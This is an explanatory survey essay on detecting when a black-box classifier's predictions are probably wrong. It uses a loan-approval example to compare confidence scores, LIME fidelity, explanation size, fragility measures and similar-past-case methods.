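# Flagging a black-box model's likely mistakes and correcting them with past cases

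## What makes a black-box prediction probably wrong?

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes black-box models as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, who sees only the inputs and outputs. The logic may be hidden because a company keeps it secret, or because the model is a neural network, whose learned numbers nobody can read as reasons. Banks, hospitals and courts use black-box models because they are often accurate, but some of their predictions are wrong, and the wrong ones look just like the right ones. Researchers have therefore tried to build separate systems that identify, from outside the black box, which predictions are probably wrong and, in some cases, correct them using past cases whose outcomes are known.

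Suppose a lender buys a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from a vendor. The classifier takes a loan application, with the applicant's income, debts, job and earlier loans, and returns "will repay" or "will default". The lender grants the loan in the first case and refuses it in the second. The lender has some reason to worry that a prediction is wrong. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 consumer records in which 29% of people had credit scores at least fifty points apart at the three big US credit bureaus. Gaps that large suggest that some of the scores were badly off, but a score alone doesn't show whether it is one of them.

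### What an outsider can see

How much a second system can do depends on what it has to work with. There are roughly four levels of access, and a lender may have several of them at once:

- The label alone. The lender can still alter an application slightly and submit it again, or fit a simpler, readable copy of the model (a surrogate) to its answers. It can also ask several models and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt, a method that Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace back to the early 1990s.
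- The label with a score, such as "will repay, 0.93". Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, assume exactly this much: a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and no knowledge of the model's form or its training data.
- The training data, or a similar set of labelled examples. Now the lender can check whether an application resembles anything the model learned from.
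- A record of outcomes, meaning what became of earlier loans. With this the lender can count mistakes directly.

A lender's record of outcomes is incomplete because it leaves out refused applicants. As the essay *Reject Inference* explains, lenders therefore build a score on one population and use it on another. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) separates processes that reveal the truth by themselves from those that don't. A cardholder eventually reports a fraudulent charge, whereas a hateful web page that slips past a filter may never be discovered. Lending belongs partly to each group. If a model wrongly predicts that an applicant will repay, the lender later sees missed payments. If it wrongly predicts a default, the lender never finds out, because the applicant doesn't get the loan.

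Limited access to the model also restricts how the lender can build the second system. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three designs. The first trains the predictor and the doubt-detector together as a single model, which isn't possible without access to the predictor's internals. The second puts a separate filter in front of the model, and the third uses the model's output. The filter works with almost any model, but its only input is the application, so in practice it mostly catches unfamiliar applications.

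### Four kinds of edge case

An edge case is an input on which a generally good model is unusually likely to fail. Hendrickx and colleagues sort the reasons into ambiguity, where the model has not captured the true relation between inputs and outcomes for similar inputs, and novelty, where the input is too different from anything in the training data. The lender, who sees the model only from outside, also needs to consider how confident the model is and whether the mistake belongs to a pattern, so four groups are more useful here than two.

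Two loan applicants can have the same income, debts and job, yet only one will repay. Their applications are ambiguous because the form doesn't contain the fact that separates them. More training data won't help, since that fact is missing from every form. Hendrickx and colleagues also call a case ambiguous when the form does contain the answer but the model is of too simple a type to use it, like a straight line that has to follow a curved border. A good score falls near the middle in the first situation but may not in the second.

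An application can also be unlike the training data. The applicant may earn a living in a way that hardly existed when the vendor collected its examples, or a recession may have changed who can pay. Most classifiers learn the boundary between outcomes but not where the training examples lay, so they can give an applicant far from all of those examples a high score without good reason.

A prediction may also be wrong because the case is a rare exception among familiar ones. Suppose thousands of applicants in the vendor's data had an old default, and most of them defaulted again. The classifier refuses a new applicant with an old default, but an identity thief took out the earlier loan. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) lists rarity among the causes of uncertain predictions and groups it with novelty. This applicant, though, resembles many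 others in the training data and differs in only one detail, so any overall measure of similarity would rate the case as ordinary.

The last kind is the confident, systematic mistake, which Attenberg and colleagues call an "unknown unknown". Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier trained on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in training, so the classifier may learn only colour and then label every white dog a cat with high confidence. Similarly, the lender's training data might include a postcode where a factory closed and nearly every borrower defaulted. The model might then refuse new residents with secure jobs, with a score of 0.99. Looking for low scores won't reveal these errors, so someone has to search for them another way. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the errors cluster in particular regions of the feature space, which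 makes the search feasible.

These kinds of mistakes overlap. A white dog is also unlike the training data, and a rare exception becomes a systematic mistake once enough similar applicants arrive. But different evidence can expose each kind. A middling score can reveal many ambiguous cases, distance from the training data can reveal unfamiliar ones, a single telling detail can reveal exceptions, and a run of past errors can reveal systematic mistakes that the model makes confidently.

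### Why the model's own score is an imperfect guide

The model's own score is an obvious and reasonable place to look for signs that a prediction is wrong. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that a neural network's top probability can be a reliable proxy for uncertainty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) cites a large comparison in which this simple score was often hard to beat. A more complex method therefore has to outperform it. But the score can fail in two different ways.

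A model's confidence score can be miscalibrated. Scores are calibrated if 90% of the predictions scored 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that raw scores are often miscalibrated. The usual fix is to rescale the scores using past outcomes, so that a raw 0.99 might become 0.93.

Calibration doesn't fix the second failure. Jiang and colleagues note that even calibrated scores may rank cases badly, so that a higher score doesn't mean a better chance of being right. In an extreme case, a classifier that is right 96% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.96 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for picking out mistakes. In a milder case, half the applicants with a score of 0.9 belong to a group for which the model is right 99% of the time, and the other half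 to a group for which it is right 81% of the time. The scores are calibrated because the average is 90%, but they can't be used to separate the two groups.

Rabanser and Papernot point out that most rescaling methods preserve the order of the scores, so if the lender checks the lowest-scoring tenth of applications, it checks the same tenth before and after rescaling. In their experiments on images in 100 categories, a standard rescaling method called temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well the score separated right predictions from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because averaging reorders the cases. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are many categories, but it can't when there are only two outcomes, as in the lender's case.

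Something similar happens with language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained one to mark, before answering, which mathematics questions it could solve. One version marked 82.4% of the questions as solvable, close to the true share of 81.8%. But its marks were right on only 79.0% of individual questions, fewer than if it had marked every question as solvable.

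Scores also get worse as new data differs more from the training data, which is when the lender needs them most. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted images and on tissue scans from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the difference grew, the score helped less to isolate the easy cases, and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence.

### From rejecting a case to warning the user

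Once the lender has some measure of doubt about a prediction, it can accept the prediction anyway, leave it in place but flag it for checking, or defer the case to a loan officer or a stronger model. It can also offer an alternative next to the original prediction, or override the original by replacing it.

The formal study of these choices began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for rejecting a case and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. If the likelier label has probability *p*, accepting it has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so the machine should accept when *p* is above 1 − *c* and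 reject otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of *c* = 0.2. For the lender, that means granting loans above a 0.8 probability of repayment, refusing them below 0.2 and sending the rest to a loan officer.

Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but a black box supplies only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different labels. These thresholds help with some distortions, but not when the model wrongly refuses an applicant with a probability of 0.99, because they still rely on the model's own probabilities to detect doubt.

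*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013), a paper that dates from a 1991 conference, addresses this problem for systems that reason with probabilities supplied by experts. A medical system, for example, may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is not in its model. Laskey argued that even a system that can't revise its model can alert the user that the model may not fit the case. The proposed test compares the main model with a much simpler one, such as a model that treats all the pieces of evidence as unrelated. If the simpler model gives the evidence a much higher probability, this suggests that the main model doesn't fit the case. The test divides the simpler model's probability by the main model's and takes the base-2 logarithm of the result. If the main model is right, the chance that this number exceeds *K* is less than 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so a value above 5 should occur less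 than once in 32 cases.

Rare things do happen, so Laskey's remedy is to look for further evidence. Suppose an application combines a very high salary with no credit history. If the applicant has just moved from abroad, and the model allows for that, a foreign address on file will make the combination much less surprising. The lender can't apply this test directly, because it requires the model's probability for the whole application, which commercial classifiers seldom provide. But the lender can still use the same division of labour, in which a second system tells the user that a prediction is doubtful without needing a better one of its own.

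In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions in consumer credit. A lender can withhold the prediction, so that the loan officer decides unaided, or show it with a yellow flag. They think the flag is legally safer under British equality law, because uncertain predictions tend to fall on under-represented groups and withholding them puts those applicants through a slower and less consistent process. They leave open whether the flag leads to better decisions, since the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can. Some practitioners already override models informally. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, practitioners described adding business rules and their own judgement to the scores, especially when models fell short of what their makers had claimed.

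### What a flag is worth

Suppose the classifier gets 400 of 10,000 predictions wrong, an error rate of 4%. A second system flags 70% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones, which is 280 mistakes and 960 correct predictions. The flag's precision, the share of flags that mark real mistakes, is 280 out of 1,240, or 22.6%. More than three in four flags are false alarms because right predictions are so much more common than wrong ones.

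The other 8,760 predictions are not flagged, so coverage is 87.6%. They include the 120 mistakes that the flag missed, so the selective risk (the error rate among unflagged predictions) is about 1.4%, down from 4%. With a perfect ranking, a classifier with 96% accuracy could reach any coverage up to 96% without errors, according to the formula that Rabanser and Papernot use. Ambiguous cases prevent this in practice.

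AUROC measures the ranking itself. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a plain yes-or-no flag, with ties counted as half, it comes to 0.80 here. That number doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, but precision depends on it heavily:

| Wrong predictions per 10,000 | Flags | Precision | Selective risk | AUROC |
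| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,060 | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.80 |
| 400 | 1,240 | 22.6% | 1.4% | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 63.6% | 7.7% | 0.80 |

The best response to a flag depends largely on precision. In the middle row, flagging saves the lender money if a check finds the right answer and costs less than 22.6% of what a mistake costs. If a loan officer decides the flagged cases, the review reduces mistakes only if the officer is right on more than 77.4% of them. Automatic override is much harder to justify, because reversing all 1,240 flagged predictions would fix 280 mistakes but create 960, raising the total from 400 to 1,080. With two possible outcomes and equally costly mistakes, reversal reduces errors only when more than half the flags are correct, as in the bottom row, where the classifier was poor to begin with.

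## Is a prediction that resists explanation more likely to be wrong?

A lender could look for a classifier's doubtful predictions by trying to explain every prediction and flagging those for which it finds no simple explanation. If the model has learned that people with heavy debts and low incomes tend to default, its scores for such people should follow a simple pattern, and a small change to an application should have a predictable effect. Where the model had few or contradictory examples to learn from, its scores may change erratically. In that case, a failed explanation might point to a probable mistake.

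There is little evidence that hard-to-explain predictions are more likely to be wrong. With LIME, a popular explanation method, most of the things that spoil an explanation are unrelated to whether the prediction is right, and some wrong predictions are very easy to explain. There is better evidence for a related signal, how easily small changes to the input would reverse the prediction, but it comes from image networks whose internals the researchers could inspect.

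### Copying a black box with a simpler model

Model induction means querying a black-box model and fitting a surrogate to its outputs. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, lists it as one of three possible ways to make AI systems explainable. The other two are to redesign neural networks to learn more readable features, and to train models that are readable to begin with. Both require control over how the vendor builds the model. Model induction only requires the ability to experiment on the finished product, so it is the only one of the three our lender can use.

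DARPA's launch slides for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed questions that users ask of an AI system, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" But their evaluation plan put identifying and correcting errors under "extra credit", after user satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. DARPA also suggested that future methods might use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning, which seems to invite plausible but false explanations.

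A surrogate can copy the whole model (a global surrogate) or only its behaviour around one prediction. Craven and Shavlik built a global surrogate in 1996 by extracting a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) from a trained neural network, a method cited in *bLIMEy* by Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019). According to *RuleMatrix* (2018), as the original model gets more complex, a global surrogate tends to become either inaccurate or too big to read, such as a tree with over 100 nodes.

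Either outcome describes the whole model, so it can't show which predictions are doubtful. The lender could flag applications where the tree and the classifier disagree, but the tree learned about borrowers only from the classifier's answers, so a disagreement gives little reason to side with the tree. A local surrogate at least produces a separate result for each prediction.

### How LIME explains one prediction

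LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and DARPA gave it as the example of model induction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a simple model can imitate a very complicated one if it only has to do so close to a single input. For a refused loan application, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It breaks the application into readable parts, such as "income between 30,000 and 40,000" or "has an earlier default". In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
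2. It creates thousands of variants by switching off random parts. In a text it deletes words, in an image it greys out patches, and in an application it moves values outside the applicant's own range.
3. It sends each variant to the classifier and records the score.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original application.
5. It chooses a small number of parts, *K*, and fits a weighted sum of them to the classifier's scores.

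The lender then sees a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative number, such as a large negative number for the earlier default and a small positive one for a long time with the same employer.

In symbols, let *f* be the black box, *g* the surrogate, *x* the application, *z* a variant and *z*′ the list of parts that are on or off in that variant. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

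L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² and π(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the black box and the surrogate. D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so when σ is small, only the nearest variants have much weight. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than *K* parts. Finding the best *K* parts would take too long, so LIME selects parts with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits the weights by least squares. Using 5,000 variants, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

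Almost all of this works with query access alone, but Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) note in *S-LIME* that the version of LIME for tabular data assumes access to the black box's training data. A lender without the vendor's data would have to substitute its own past applications.

The surrogate's fidelity is usually measured with a local R². Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, write it as

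R² = 1 − Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² / Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *f̄*]²,

where *f̄* is the average score in the neighbourhood. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the black box perfectly on the variants. At 0 it does no better than a constant, and below 0 it does worse.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box behaves very unevenly even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested showing the user an estimate of how faithful each explanation is. LIME produces this estimate for every prediction, so the lender could easily flag the predictions where it is low.

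R² compares the black box with a simpler copy of it and doesn't use the true outcome. Laskey's test also compares a complicated model with a simple one, but it checks both against the actual evidence. A low R² can therefore be a sign of error only if models happen to be harder to copy where they are wrong.

### Rules, programs and failed searches

Other methods explain a prediction with a rule. The best known is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an anchor as a subset of the input's features that ideally ensures the model's decision. For a refused applicant, the anchor might be "earlier default, and debts above half of income". If the classifier refuses 98 of every 100 variants that meet both conditions, whatever else changes, the rule is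 a good summary of its behaviour in that region. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016) proposes short computer programs as explanations, which can combine conditions in more ways than a weighted sum can.

"No clear explanation" means something different for each method. With LIME, it means a low R², or a list of important features that changes when the user runs the method again. With Anchors, it means no short rule holds reliably. For methods that collect every feature needed to guarantee the prediction, it means the collection is very large.

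A search for rules can also fail because it is hard. In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to decide whether a car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. The network was about 99% accurate. They varied the distance in steps of one metre, noted where the network's answer changed, and gave those cases to a program that searches for logical rules. The program could not solve the full problem, with three colours, but when they kept only the cases with a red light, it found the rule that the car stops within 60 metres and otherwise goes. The network was equally accurate in both searches, which differed only in size.

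The same experiment also contains some mistakes that are very easy to describe. At an amber light, the rule behind the training data was to stop between 10 and 80 metres. According to the outputs that Paçacı and colleagues list, the network stopped at 9 metres and drove on at 79, so it was wrong at both distances. But "stop from 9 to 78 metres" is just as short and clear as the correct rule. (Their English translation of the red-light rule, incidentally, came out backwards, with the car driving on when it is close to the light.)

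### A right prediction with no explanation and a wrong one with a perfect explanation

Two small examples show that fidelity and correctness can differ widely. Suppose a lender offers loans in dollars and in the local currency, and its applicants earn in one or the other. Let *x*₁ be +1 if the applicant earns dollars and −1 if not, and let *x*₂ be +1 for a dollar loan and −1 for a local one. The classifier returns 1, for "will repay", whenever the two have the same sign. Suppose this is exactly right, because every borrower whose income and debt are in different currencies fails to repay when the exchange rate moves.

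There are only four possible points. The classifier returns 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear surrogate has the form *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂. The classifier's average output is 0.5 both for applicants who earn dollars and for those who don't, so the best *b*₁ is zero. The same is true of *b*₂, which leaves the constant 0.5. That constant is off by 0.5 at each of the four points, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squared deviations of the outputs from their average also add up to 1, so R² = 1 − 1/1 = 0. The surrogate gives neither currency any weight, although together they fully determine the output. Adding the product *x*₁*x*₂ to the surrogate would make it fit perfectly, with *f* = 0.5 + 0.5*x*₁*x*₂.

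This calculation gives the four points equal weight, which LIME wouldn't do. Suppose a variant with one changed currency has weight *w*, compared with 1 for the original. Under LIME's formula with straight-line distance, a variant with both currencies changed has weight *w*². The local R² is then (1 − *w*)² / (1 + *w*²), which is 0 for *w* = 1, 0.2 for *w* = 0.5 and about 0.8 for *w* = 0.1. So the same correct prediction can look impossible or fairly easy to explain, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the user picks.

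Conversely, a prediction can be easy to explain and still be wrong. The earlier classifier that refuses everyone from the postcode with the closed factory gives a score of 0 for that postcode and 1 for all others. A surrogate with postcode as its only feature reproduces it exactly, so R² is 1 at any neighbourhood width that includes some variants from other postcodes. The matching rule has one condition, so no explanation could be simpler, but the prediction is wrong for a new resident with a secure job.

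Ribeiro and colleagues trained a real model of this kind to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterward, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

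The explanations helped people find the fault here because they were clear. The students could see that the model relied on the snow in the background, and they knew that snow doesn't determine whether an animal is a husky or a wolf. A text classifier that had to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity had a similar fault. It was 94% accurate on its own test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy on religious and atheist web pages was 57.3%. In both cases, a person with some knowledge of the subject could spot the bad reason. A flag that reacts only to unclear explanations would probably have missed these predictions.

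A wrong prediction can have a sensible explanation. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and the authors say that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong. The network scored "electric guitar" at 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. Those two scores would have been more useful than the explanation to anyone looking for doubtful predictions.

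SHAP explains a prediction by dividing its score among the input features. By design, these contributions should add up to the model's score whether the score is right or wrong, yet people sometimes take fidelity as evidence that a model is right. Nanduri and colleagues used SHAP to explain a neural network they had trained to detect faults in power lines, which had 99.0% accuracy. Their explanations had a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998, and they concluded that this makes the model "very reliable".

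The study lists the contributions for one correct prediction and one mistake. Added to the starting value of 0.445, both sets come to about zero, so the network predicted no fault with near certainty in both cases. A random forest in the same study had lower fidelity than the network, at 0.985, but made fewer mistakes, 0.3% against 1.0%. This is only one pair of models, but it counts against inferring accuracy from fidelity.

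### Why explanations fail

At least five things can produce a low R² or an unstable explanation. Three of them are faults in the explanation method.

The simplest cause of an unstable explanation is chance. LIME draws random variants of an input, so two runs on the same input can select different features. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often it chose each feature. One of their classifiers separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography and was right on 92% of test documents. For one document, LIME chose the same three relevant words every time, but for another it chose uninformative words. Its explanations for a model of criminal risk scores were consistent from run to run. Users can't infer much about a prediction from this kind of instability until they have drawn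 enough variants to rule out noise.

The width of the neighbourhood is harder to get right. Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME on artificial data where they knew which features mattered. Three features sorted the cases into six groups, and each group had its own three features that decided the answer. At its default width, LIME mostly reported the features that sorted the cases into groups. When the researchers made the neighbourhood ten times narrower for a case in one group, LIME reported the features that decided that case. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports a similar failure on two interlocking half-moons of points. LIME's fidelity was poor where the boundary near the input ran differently from the boundary of the whole dataset.

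A neighbourhood can also be too narrow. When Gaudel and colleagues explained a model that classifies wines, reducing σ from the default of 0.75 to 0.1 made every weight in the explanation zero. Nearly all the sample weight went to the original input, which left LIME with practically a single point to learn from. Their corrected version, s-LIME, generates the variants at a suitable distance instead of generating them anywhere and discounting the distant ones.

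The readable parts may also be the wrong ones for explaining a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch of such a photograph accounts for the label, because the tone is everywhere. With tables of data, LIME sorts numbers such as income into bands, then must generate an exact income within the band before it can query the model. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of randomness that earlier studies had noticed but not explained.

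The remaining two causes have more to do with the prediction. One is that the black box's boundary curves, or that features interact, as the currencies did. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced LIME's straight-line surrogate with one that can bend, and drew the variants closer to the input. Across five datasets, one of them about credit, this reduced the typical gap between surrogate and black box by 64.8% on average. The black boxes that LIME had copied badly were unchanged, so they made the same mistakes as before. Much of their apparent resistance to explanation came from using straight lines and poor sampling.

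Still, a complicated decision boundary may be a weak reason to doubt a prediction. The model may have fitted the boundary to a few odd training examples, or the two outcomes may overlap in that region. A prediction may also resist explanation because the input is unfamiliar. The model is more likely to be wrong on such an input and may also behave erratically, but it may equally well behave smoothly, in which case the explanation will look fine.

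An explanation can fail because a prediction is very secure. Sokol and colleagues point out that a local surrogate needs variants that get different answers, or clearly different probabilities, from the black box. If the classifier gives every variant of an application the same high score, it would approve the applicant almost regardless of the details, but the surrogate has nothing to fit, and R² is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

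As a rough example, suppose that 4% of all predictions are wrong and that the lender flags those with a low R². Suppose also that a fifth of the flagged predictions involve unfamiliar inputs, on which the model is wrong 20% of the time. The other four-fifths have a low R² for reasons unrelated to error, so 4% of them are wrong. In total, 7.2% of the flagged predictions are wrong. The flag is somewhat informative, but about thirteen of every fourteen flags are false alarms. The lender could improve it by repeating the explanation with more variants, other widths and a more flexible surrogate, and flagging only the predictions whose R² stays low. Most of that effort would go into removing faults that the explanation method introduced.

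R² doesn't reliably show whether an explanation is correct either. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) describes an experiment on sound recordings in which the researchers knew which segment had determined the prediction. Explanations that picked the right segment had only slightly higher fidelity than those that picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

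*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests LIME's explanations as rules for making predictions on three lending datasets. Their false positive rates, meaning the share of cases the model answered negatively that LIME's rules answered positively, were 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. A lender who took these explanations for the model's policy would be misled about a fair number of applicants.

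### Explanation size as a warning sign

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that predictions with awkward explanations are more often wrong. Their method, VeriX+, explains an image network's prediction by finding a set of pixels that guarantees it. If those pixels keep their values, the prediction provably stays the same even when the others change by up to a chosen amount, ε, in any combination. The set is also minimal, meaning that the method can't remove any pixel from it without losing this guarantee.

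To find such a set, VeriX+ first ranks the pixels by how much changing each one could lower the network's output for the predicted label. It starts with the pixels that seem to matter least and passes them in batches to a program that checks mathematical statements about neural networks. If the program proves that no allowed change to the batch can alter the prediction, those pixels stay out of the explanation. If it can't, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again, until it isolates the single pixels that must be included.

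Wu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with ε set at 5%. The average explanation contained 177 pixels when the network read the digit correctly and 399 when it did not. These averages exclude images where no change of that size to any of the pixels could alter the prediction. A second network, trained to withstand deliberately altered images, had smaller explanations but a similar gap, averaging 128 pixels for correct predictions and 311 for incorrect ones.

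They then built a detector to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, using the size of the explanation and the network's confidence. They collected 500 predictions of each kind for the digits, and did the same for a set of traffic-sign photographs called GTSRB. For each set, they trained a simple classifier on 700 predictions and tested it on the other 300. It was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. They found size alone "competitive" with confidence alone, so it's unclear how much size added to the combined result.

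Explanation size was better than confidence at detecting images of a kind the network wasn't built for. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 traffic signs and 300 small photographs of everyday objects and animals, all in black and white. Size separated the digits from the photographs with an AUROC of 93%, and from the traffic signs with an AUROC of 98%. This was an easy test, though, because the other images look very different from digits. A lender's unfamiliar applicants would probably be harder to detect, because they fill in the same form as everyone else and most of their answers are ordinary.

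The test was also easier than real use, because half of the error detector's test cases were mistakes. The smaller of the two digit networks is right on 93.8% of ordinary digits, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right that often too. Suppose the 82% detector caught 82% of that network's mistakes and passed 82% of its correct predictions. Out of 10,000 digits, it would flag about 510 of the 620 mistakes and about 1,690 correct predictions, so fewer than one flag in four would mark a real mistake.

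Explanation size is also hard to compare across situations. When the digits had been deliberately altered to fool networks, the original network's correct predictions had explanations averaging 466 pixels, compared with 399 for its mistakes on ordinary digits. A threshold chosen on ordinary images would therefore flag most correct predictions on altered ones.

The networks were tiny by current standards. The smaller digit network had two hidden layers of ten units each, and one explanation took about 28 seconds. An explanation for the larger traffic-sign network took about four minutes. The proofs also require the network's weights, which a vendor would have but a lender usually wouldn't, so the lender could only ask the vendor to run the method and pass on the explanation sizes.

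The size of the set may measure how fragile the prediction is. A large set means that many pixels must keep their values for the prediction to be safe, so the image probably lies close to a boundary between two labels. I therefore read the experiment more as evidence that fragile predictions are often wrong than as evidence about explanations in general. LIME's R² doesn't measure fragility, since the currency and postcode classifiers both reverse their answer after a single change but had R² values of 0 and 1 respectively.

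### Measuring fragility directly

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, base a confidence score on how easily a prediction changes when its input is altered. Testing this with purely random changes is impractical for inputs with thousands of pixels, because most such changes affect nothing important. Their method first computes an attribution for each feature, a number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. It then changes features at random, choosing each feature *j* with probability proportional to |*Aⱼ*/*xⱼ*|, where *Aⱼ* is the attribution and *xⱼ* the feature's value. The confidence score is the share of altered inputs that keep the original label.

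Jha and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. When they masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the network still predicted "yawl". They then added a printed patch designed to make the network predict "banana". Masking the top pixels now changed the prediction from "banana" back to "yawl" in many of the altered images, so the score was low. They argue that masking exposes wrong predictions on attacked or unfamiliar images because those predictions often depend on a small cluster of features.

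In their tests, the score was low on attacked images and on unfamiliar ones. When they rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and the score fell together. So the score follows accuracy from one set of images to another. A flag for single predictions needs the network's mistakes to score lower than its correct predictions among ordinary images, which these tests don't show.

The two lending examples show why it might not. Suppose each altered application differs from the original in one important feature. Changing either currency reverses the currency classifier's prediction, and changing the postcode reverses the postcode classifier's refusal. Both predictions get a score of zero, though the first is right and the second may be wrong. The score flags the postcode mistake, which R² missed, but it would also flag every other refusal in that postcode, including the correct ones.

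Access is less of an obstacle for Jha and colleagues' method than for VeriX+. The method requires neither training data nor past outcomes, but it calculates attributions from the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. A lender with query access could instead estimate attributions, for example with the black-box version of SHAP that Nanduri and colleagues used. It is an open question whether the score would work as well with these estimates.

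Few studies seem to have tested LIME directly as an error detector, including in 2025 and 2026. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation under the heading "Should I trust this prediction?", but it didn't measure whether predictions were correct. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. LIME identified such predictions better than the alternatives did.

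The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a few thousand predictions with known outcomes, calculate the local R² for each, and run LIME several times to see whether it selects the same features. They could then report how well each measure ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The most important comparison is with the model's own score, which takes one query per application, while LIME takes thousands.

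## How do similar past cases show that a prediction is doubtful?

A lender's records show whether past borrowers similar to an applicant repaid their loans. LIME and the fragility tests can't show this because they work by querying the black box. If the classifier predicts that an applicant will repay, but seven of the ten most similar past borrowers defaulted, the lender has a reason, independent of the classifier's own score, to check the prediction.

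Judging a new case by the outcomes of similar past cases is a form of case-based reasoning, and the stored cases are called a case base. The trust score, the Interpretable Confidence Measure and COBB turn such comparisons into a number. They seem to help most when the black box is fairly weak and the data has few features. For well-trained image networks, the model's own score has usually been at least as good.

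### Similar problems, similar outcomes

These methods all assume that similar problems have similar outcomes. In *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) conclude that a black-box answer deserves less confidence when it conflicts with the outcomes of similar problems.

The assumption is safer for an applicant in the middle of a group of reliable borrowers, whose neighbours nearly all repaid, than for one near the boundary between the two outcomes, whose neighbours include both people who repaid and people who didn't. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) proves that, with enough data, a nearest-neighbour prediction will probably match that of the best possible classifier, except in a band around the boundary. The width of the band depends partly on how close the neighbours are, so a small case base is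 least useful for borderline applicants.

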